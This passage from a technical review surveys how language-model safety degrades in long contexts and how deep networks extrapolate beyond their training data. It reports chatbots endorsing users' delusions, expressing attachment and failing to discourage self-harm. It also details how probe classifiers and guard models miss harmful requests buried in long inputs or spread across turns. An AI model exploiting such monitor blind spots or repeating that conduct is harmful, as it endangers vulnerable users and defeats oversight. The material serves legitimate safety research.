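The classifier judged more of the user's messages safe as the conversations went on, but the assistant's replies kept getting worse. Something in the conversation history therefore probably contributed to the decline, although a mild message can still pursue a harmful aim. Salmani and Lewis point out that the number of turns, the user's pressure and the assistant's earlier concessions all increased together.

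*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) came closer to holding the request fixed. It used 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the conversations of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The tested model replied to each user message in an excerpt, but the researchers left its replies out of the later text, so every model received the same history. They then added earlier messages from the same conversation before the excerpt.

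GPT-5.4's rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when 350 more earlier messages were included. Excerpts without enough earlier messages were excluded from the longer condition but kept in the baseline, so part of the increase could come from the change in sample. Companion plots in the paper address this by using the same excerpts across conditions.

A longer history also contains more examples of the assistant behaving badly, and a model may continue the pattern, as in the self-conditioning experiments. Moore and colleagues therefore controlled for how often the same behaviour occurred in earlier assistant replies. Each additional 100 messages still raised delusional behaviour (such as endorsing a delusion) by about 4 percentage points and expressions of attachment to the user by about 6, and lowered attempts to discourage harm by about 4. The effects on flattery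 and on actively helping with harm were indistinguishable from zero.

This is the best evidence that more history can weaken safe behaviour even when the latest message stays the same. It doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the added messages came from the same troubled conversations and gave the model more information about the user's beliefs. GPT-4o also wrote most of the earlier replies, and a conversation with GPT-5.4 alone might never have reached such a point.

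Adding unrelated text is a cleaner way to test the effect of length. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents the same tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding. With random tokens as padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, but the paper gives two different final levels, about 10% and half the original rate. GPT-5's rate stayed high.

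Length alone can therefore raise or lower refusal rates. It also reduced general ability, with GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks falling from 80% to 40% and Grok 4 Fast's falling to zero. A model can refuse more often because it is confused, or less often without becoming able to do more harm.

Models can also continue to refuse most clearly stated harmful requests in long inputs. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) found that 15 models responded safely to explicit harmful requests an average of 100% of the time with no added text, 96% with 16K tokens and 95% with 64K.

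An older benchmark, *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), suggests a much larger effect. It tested models from 2024 with documents averaging 5,424 words, and GPT-4o's safety rate was 40.4% with the document and 73.7% without it. However, a case with a document counted as safe only if the model responded safely both when the instruction came before the document and when it came after. If the two responses were independent and each was safe 73.7% of the time, this rule alone would lower the rate to 54.3%. The documents were also on the same subject as the risky instruction, and Lu and colleagues found that relevant text increased the risk, as did longer inputs.

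Subject matter also affects how a model behaves in conversations of equal length. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activations of Qwen 3 32B through 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The activations stayed in the range typical of a helpful assistant during coding and writing, but drifted far outside it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about AI. Since people probably have their longest personal conversations on subjects like these, comparing long and short chats from real use would mix the effects of length and subject.

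### A cleaner test

A test of the effect of conversation length would keep the exact wording of the final request, the model, the system prompt and the sampling settings fixed, and vary the history one factor at a time.

| History before the request | Factor added |
|---|---|
| None | Baseline |
| Long, on a neutral subject | Length |
| Equally long, on the subject of the request | Subject matter |
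| The same, with earlier requests that the assistant refused | The user's persistence |
| The same, with earlier requests that the assistant granted | Agreement with its own earlier replies |

The long histories would need to match each other in number of tokens and number of turns. The judge should read only the request and the final reply, because a long history could affect its verdict too. Testing harmless requests after the same histories would show whether the model had lost ability in general.

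Two studies already use parts of this design. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compares 16-turn conversations with and without a delusional belief, keeping the user's level of distress the same. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) varies the length of conversations around the same true-or-false questions and finds that the effects of length differ between models, though it measures accuracy instead of safety.

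Even a clear effect of length would not show that safety training is the cause. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a model on safe replies at the end of long conversations, and another on the same replies in short conversations. If only the first copy stayed safe in long conversations, the range of lengths in post-training would be a likely cause.

### Classifiers that read activations

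A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, and developers can use it to detect dangerous requests with little computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short inputs. The long test inputs contained a harmful request among a large amount of ordinary code, and comparable harmless inputs averaged over 900,000 tokens. The table shows error rates in percent.

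| Probe | Attacks missed, short inputs | Attacks missed, long inputs | False alarms, long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Attention within a sliding window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Highest-scoring tokens only | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |

The linear probe fails on long inputs because it averages scores over all tokens, which dilutes the scores of the harmful ones. Suppose that 50 harmful tokens score +8 each and all other tokens score −1. In an input of 200 tokens, the average is 1.25, high enough to flag an attack. In an input of 900,000 tokens, it is almost exactly −1. An attention probe can give more weight to the harmful tokens, but its softmax still gives some weight to all the others.

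The sliding-window probe scores an input by the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, so ordinary text elsewhere can't lower the score. But a longer input has more chances to cause a false alarm. If each window had an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering by mistake, an input with 900,000 windows would cause a false alarm 59% of the time. This may be why the probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens had more false alarms.

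Training on long inputs fixed the attention probe without changing its design, but required 22 times the resources. The sliding window worked nearly as well with only short training inputs. Its success suggests that the activations remained readable in very long inputs, and that the original probes failed mostly because of how they combined the activations.

Guard models, which are separate models that screen text for safety, can also fail on long inputs. *LongGuard* (2026) studies ways to fix these failures without retraining the models.

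None of these designs reliably detects attacks in which a harmful aim emerges only over several turns. The sliding-window probe missed 26.3% of such attacks, and the attention probe trained on long inputs missed 29.3%. A probe with a ten-token window can detect a dangerous passage anywhere in a long text, but it can't directly compare messages that are far apart.

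## Comparison with other out-of-distribution failures of deep networks

Image classifiers lose accuracy on blurred photographs, on drawings of objects they learned from photographs, and on pictures from a later year. These inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning they were absent from or very rare in the training data. Research on these shifts offers two accounts of what a deep network does far from its training data. In one, the output drifts towards a constant, and in the other it grows without limit. These accounts suggest opposite failures for a language model at positions past its training window.

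### An ordered shift of known size

The distance between drawings and photographs is hard to measure. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) estimates such distances by training a small classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs. The score is the average probability the classifier gives that a test input came from the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets look the same and 1 if they are perfectly separable. The score can mislead, because a test set containing only one kind of training image is easy to tell from the full training set but may be no harder for the network being tested.

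Sequence length can be measured directly. An experimenter can move from position 2,048 to position 8,192 by adding text, often without changing the correct answer. Other shifts have only some of these advantages. Image noise can also be added in measured amounts, but it destroys evidence about the correct label. Dates have an order, but the correct answers may change over time, and future data can't be collected in advance.

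More context should on average make a language model's predictions more certain, so a drop in certainty past its context window is a sign of failure. For a noisy image, however, lower certainty may be the right response.

A sequence's length in tokens is an imperfect measure of how unfamiliar it is to a model. Yudin's arithmetic models failed at positions earlier than those they were trained on, and recurrent models trained with state passing kept a low position-wise perplexity far past their training window.

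### Drift towards a constant output

Kang and colleagues compare a network's outputs with the best constant guess, the single output that gives the lowest average training loss if the network ignores its input:

$$c^* = \arg\min_c \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(c, y_i)$$

For a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, the constant prediction that minimises the training loss is the share of each class in the training data. For a network that predicts numbers with squared error, it is the average training value.

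The experiments used eight datasets, most of them made up of images. The shifts included added noise and blur, sketches in place of photographs, clip art in place of product pictures, and skin images from patients in other countries. The image models were convolutional networks, and the text model was DistilBERT, a small transformer. As the classifier's score rose, the outputs moved closer to the best constant. This held for three loss functions, including one for networks that predict both a value and its uncertainty. Those networks predicted more uncertainty on stranger inputs, so the drift can't just come from all outputs getting smaller.

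The evidence for text is weaker because it comes from one dataset of Amazon reviews by new users. Kang and colleagues also kept only the reviews the model misclassified, to make the shift larger. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection could have produced some of the drift.

Their explanation starts from a single layer, which computes $W\phi(x) + b$, where $\phi(x)$ is the layer's input, $W$ is a weight matrix, and $b$ is a bias that doesn't depend on $x$. If the first term shrinks, the bias determines more of the result. For example, a classifier trained on 80% cats and 20% dogs might have final biases that reproduce those shares. If a clear picture of a dog adds 5 to the dog score before the softmax, the probability of "dog" is 97%. If the same features have a fifth of their usual strength, it is 40%, and if they vanish, it is 20%.

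Kang and colleagues measured these steps in networks that classify digits and small photographs. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, $W\phi(x)$ became smaller in the later layers, and less of $\phi(x)$ lay in the directions that the weights amplify most. When they set the features in a late layer to zero, the remaining biases produced an output close to the best constant output. A larger network trained on ImageNet showed the same trends, as did small networks with and without normalisation layers.

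They also prove a version of this for idealised networks. Training tends to produce weight matrices that respond strongly to little more than one direction, so features outside that direction fade from layer to layer. The final bias depends only on the training examples closest to the decision boundary, so it matches the best constant only if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

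The pattern has exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered images of digits to fool a classifier, the features grew and the outputs moved away from the constant. A network that estimates age from faces drifted towards the constant on blurred pictures but away from it on pictures with speckled noise. It predicted higher ages for the speckled pictures, and Kang and colleagues suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

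### Outputs that diverge

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) argues that some networks do the opposite. A network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass on positive ones unchanged, computes a function made of straight pieces, and the outermost piece continues forever beyond the last training example. If such a network learns $x^2$ from values of x between −3 and 3, its prediction past 3 is roughly 6x − 9. At x = 6 it predicts 27 instead of 36, and the error keeps growing as x increases. A network with GELU units, a smooth alternative common in transformers, returned about 1,100 at x = 200 instead of 40,000.

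The same networks can extrapolate perfectly if the target function is made of straight pieces and the training data includes every corner. Rocha and colleagues give the absolute value of x as an example. A network's behaviour far from its training data therefore depends on whether its form suits the target.

Rocha and colleagues limit their claim to networks that predict unbounded numbers and have no normalisation layers, and accept Kang and colleagues' result outside that setting. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) supports this limit. It proves that, for some training sets, infinitely wide networks without normalisation can produce arbitrarily large outputs far from the data, while adding a single normalisation layer keeps the expected output bounded for any training set. In small experiments, the outputs of networks with normalisation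 levelled off outside the training range wherever the layer was placed. The guarantee depends on training by gradient descent, because other weights that fit the data equally well can still give unbounded outputs.

Softmax keeps a language model's probabilities between 0 and 1, but the scores that enter it could grow without bound. If one token's score outgrew another's by 0.01 at every position past the window, the ratio of their probabilities would grow by a factor of 22,000 after 1,000 positions. Rocha and colleagues cite Hein and colleagues, who showed that ReLU classifiers can become arbitrarily confident far from their training data.

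Current language models normalise their final internal state before computing these scores, which rules out unlimited growth. With root-mean-square normalisation, a state of d numbers has a length of at most $g\sqrt{d}$, where g is the largest learned scale. If $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the output vectors of two tokens, their scores differ by at most

$$\|w_a - w_b\|\; g\sqrt{d}$$

With d = 4,096, g = 1 and two output vectors whose difference has length 0.5, the logits can differ by at most 32. At that limit, one token is about $8 \times 10^{13}$ times as probable as the other. Normalisation therefore prevents divergence but still allows very confident errors.

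### Predictions for unfamiliar positions

For a language model, the best constant guess is the overall frequency of each token. Let p be those frequencies and c any fixed prediction. The average loss is

$$-\sum_w p(w)\log c(w) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,c)$$

where H(p) is the entropy of the frequencies. The divergence is zero only if c = p. A model that drifted all the way to the constant would thus predict "the" and the comma at about their usual rates, whatever the text said.

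Language models have a mechanism that could produce this drift. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found that in four model families, a single direction in the output matrix encodes token frequencies. They split the final state into a part along this direction and a remainder, which gives

$$P(w \mid \text{context}) \propto p(w)^{\lambda}\, L(w)$$

Here L(w) is the part that comes from the context, and λ measures how much the model relies on overall frequency. In Wikipedia passages, λ was high at the start and fell as the context grew. It stayed high when Liu and colleagues shuffled the tokens, and jumped when they switched to another article after 100 or 200 tokens. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, reducing λ to 65% of its value cut errors on maths problems by about 14%, so the direction affects the output.

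These measurements stop at about 300 tokens, well inside the window. If the drift towards a constant also occurs past the window, λ should rise there even though the text continues normally. The table compares this prediction with the pattern expected from confident errors.

| Measurement past the window | Drift towards token frequencies | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the prediction | Rises towards H(p) | Stays low or falls |
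| Divergence from token frequencies | Shrinks | Stays large |
| Average loss | Approaches H(p) | Can go far above H(p) |

Loss alone often can't show whether a model is making confident errors. Chen and colleagues reported that LLaMA 7B's perplexity exceeded 1,000 at twice its context window, which could happen with or without such errors. A perplexity above 32,000, the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, would be worse than guessing uniformly and would have to involve confident errors.

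No known study has measured output entropy or reliance on token frequencies past the training window, so both predictions remain untested. The nearest evidence concerns hidden states. In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) trained variants of TinyLlama with a window of 2,048 tokens and ran them on 8,192. They averaged the hidden states at each position over many texts, which removes most of the content and leaves the effect of position. In the variants whose perplexity rose past the window, the averages there quickly diverged from all those inside it. The averages and perplexity stayed stable in two variants that limited attention to nearby tokens. The comparison used cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so it can't show whether the states shrank, as Kang and colleagues' mechanism requires.

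Li and colleagues found that attention outputs vary less as inputs get longer, which resembles the shrinking features in image networks. But the residual connection still carries the current token's vector, so a model that lost the signal from attention might predict what usually follows that token rather than fall back on overall token frequencies. By contrast, *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?* (2024) reports that at unseen lengths, noise in distant text has too much influence on the representations of models with RoPE, so these models still respond to their input. The two causes of failure that *Jet-Long* lists could produce both patterns in one model, since diluted attention could weaken the signal from the text and unseen angles could give some irrelevant tokens high scores.

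A test would have to account for how confidence normally changes with context length inside the window. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, studied three models with windows of at least 100K tokens and found that predictions became more confident as the context grew, even when they were wrong. A test could control for this by predicting the same tokens twice, once with the full text and once with only the last part that fits in the window. Higher entropy and λ with the full text would support a drift towards token frequencies, while lower entropy and higher loss would support confident errors.

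Fine-tuning may also change the constant. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports that fine-tuned models default, on unfamiliar questions, to the kind of response they learned to give to unfamiliar training examples. A chat model might then fall back on a stock reply at late positions.

### Shortcut learning

A network can also fail by continuing to do what worked in training. In shortcut learning, it relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but doesn't determine it. If Kang and colleagues are right about the age network, uneven texture was such a shortcut. It worked on ordinary faces, but speckled pictures had a much more uneven texture, so the network gave wrong answers that were far from the constant.

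Position can also serve as a shortcut. The attention heads with learned position vectors that Singh and colleagues studied kept attending to roughly the same position on longer sequences. Their output still depended on the token at that position, so it was neither constant nor divergent.

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, analyse when training produces a rule of this kind. In their task, a special trigger token occurs twice, and the model has to repeat the token that followed it the first time. Every training sequence has the same number of filler tokens, ℓ, before the first trigger as between the answer and the second trigger. With ℓ = 3, the order is

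filler, filler, filler, trigger, answer, filler, filler, filler, trigger

If every training sequence consists of ℓ filler tokens, a trigger, the answer, ℓ more filler tokens and the trigger again, the second trigger is at position T = 2ℓ + 3 and the answer is at (T + 1)/2. For ℓ = 3, these are positions 9 and 5. A model can find the answer by taking the middle token of the sequence, or by finding the earlier trigger and copying the token after it, a mechanism called an induction head. Both methods are always right in training. If a test sequence instead has one filler token before the first trigger and five after the answer, the second trigger is still at position 9, but the answer is at position 3. Taking the middle token now gives a filler token, while copying the token after the earlier trigger still gives the answer.

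### How diverse the training data must be

Kawata and colleagues study a single attention layer after one large gradient step on its value weights and one on its query and key weights. An induction head normally needs two layers, so they include the previous token's identity in each token's input vector. The result depends on how much the filler length varies in training. If $q_\ell$ is the share of sequences with filler length ℓ, they measure diversity by

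$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

A lower R means more diverse data. R is 1 if every sequence has ℓ = 3, and 0.27 if ℓ is spread evenly from 3 to 8.

The formula follows from which links each training sequence strengthens. A sequence with filler length ℓ strengthens the link from position 2ℓ + 3 to position ℓ + 2 by an amount roughly proportional to 1/ℓ. Sequences with other filler lengths strengthen other positional links, so the strongest positional link receives only the largest single contribution, $\max q_\ell/\ell$. All the sequences strengthen the link from a trigger to the token after its earlier occurrence, which gives the sum. If there are N different triggers, each trigger's link receives 1/N of that sum. These content links are therefore stronger than the strongest positional link if R is below a threshold proportional to 1/N.

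With unlimited data, the theorem gives two limits, both of order 1/N. Below the lower limit, the model finds the answer for every combination of filler lengths that fits in its maximum length, and above the upper limit it fails on some of them. The theorem shows how the threshold scales with N but not its exact value, and it does not determine what happens between the limits.

The effect has the same direction in experiments. With two triggers, a model trained only on ℓ = 3 linked position 9 to position 5, while one trained on lengths 3 to 8 mostly matched triggers. A three-layer transformer with standard training also did better on unequal filler lengths as the training lengths became more varied, though the change was less abrupt than in the theory.

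The unequal combinations never occur in training, so diverse data can lead to the right rule without covering the test cases. The RASP-L conjecture likewise relies on varied training data to rule out shortcuts. Longer sequences also help. Spreading ℓ evenly from 8 to 13 gives R = 0.21, compared with 0.27 for 3 to 8, although both ranges contain six lengths. To get below 1/N as efficiently as possible per sequence, the share of each length should rise in proportion to ℓ, up to N. In ordinary training windows, however, long distances are rarer than short ones.

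Kawata and colleagues use absolute positions in their analysis and leave open which shortcuts relative encodings allow. A model with RoPE can't learn to attend to the middle of the sequence from relative distance alone, but it could learn to attend a fixed distance back if its training data rewarded that.

### Coverage and reweighting

The usual remedy for a distribution shift is to train on more of the test distribution. The network then no longer has to extrapolate, so it matters less whether it would have drifted towards a constant, diverged or followed a shortcut. Covering more positions can take little compute, since randomised positions let short sequences use late indices.

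If the training data has some examples of late positions but too few, reweighting is an alternative. Let p(t) and q(t) again be the shares of training and test tokens at position t. Multiplying each training loss by q(t)/p(t) gives

$$\sum_t p(t)\,\frac{q(t)}{p(t)}\,l(t) = \sum_t q(t)\,l(t)$$

so the average loss counts each position as often as the test does. The cost is noise. Suppose late tokens make up 10% of training and 50% of the test. Each late token gets a weight of 5 and each early one a weight of 0.56. For tokens with equal variance, the weighted average over 1,000 of them is then as noisy as a plain average over $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2 = 360$. If late tokens make up only 0.1% of training, that number falls to about 4.

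Weights also matter less if a large network can fit every training example perfectly. Its best solutions all have zero loss under any positive weights, so the weights can only influence which of these solutions training reaches. They matter more if the network has to trade errors on common examples against errors on rare ones, or if training stops before the network has learned the rare ones. The second condition is likely to hold for language models, because pretraining usually goes through most text only a few times. The gains that Zhu and colleagues got from giving long-context tokens slightly more weight are consistent with this.

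Reweighting also corrects only the differences the weights account for. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) divides shifts into observable and unobservable parts, and argues that established methods address only the observable part. Weights based on position can correct for how often late tokens occur, but not for differences in the kind of text before them. That may be why extra weight on late window positions helped so little in Zhu and colleagues' comparison.

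If p(t) is zero, the weight q(t)/p(t) is undefined, and any finite weight would have no effect because the training loss has no term for position t. Two models that agree at every trained position therefore have the same weighted loss, however much they differ elsewhere. Singh and colleagues prove that the gradient for an unused position vector is zero, and reweighting the loss doesn't change that.

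When positions share parameters, reweighting the training data can still affect unseen positions indirectly. In Kawata and colleagues' task, moving weight from short filler lengths to longer ones can lower R and favour the rule based on content. Checking whether this has happened requires a test on unequal filler lengths, because both rules fit every training example and the weighted training loss can't distinguish them.

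New information about unseen positions has to come from new examples, or from assumptions that developers build into the model or its training. *SeqPE* (2025) builds in such an assumption through an extra training objective that transfers the relations between the encodings of trained positions to untrained ones.
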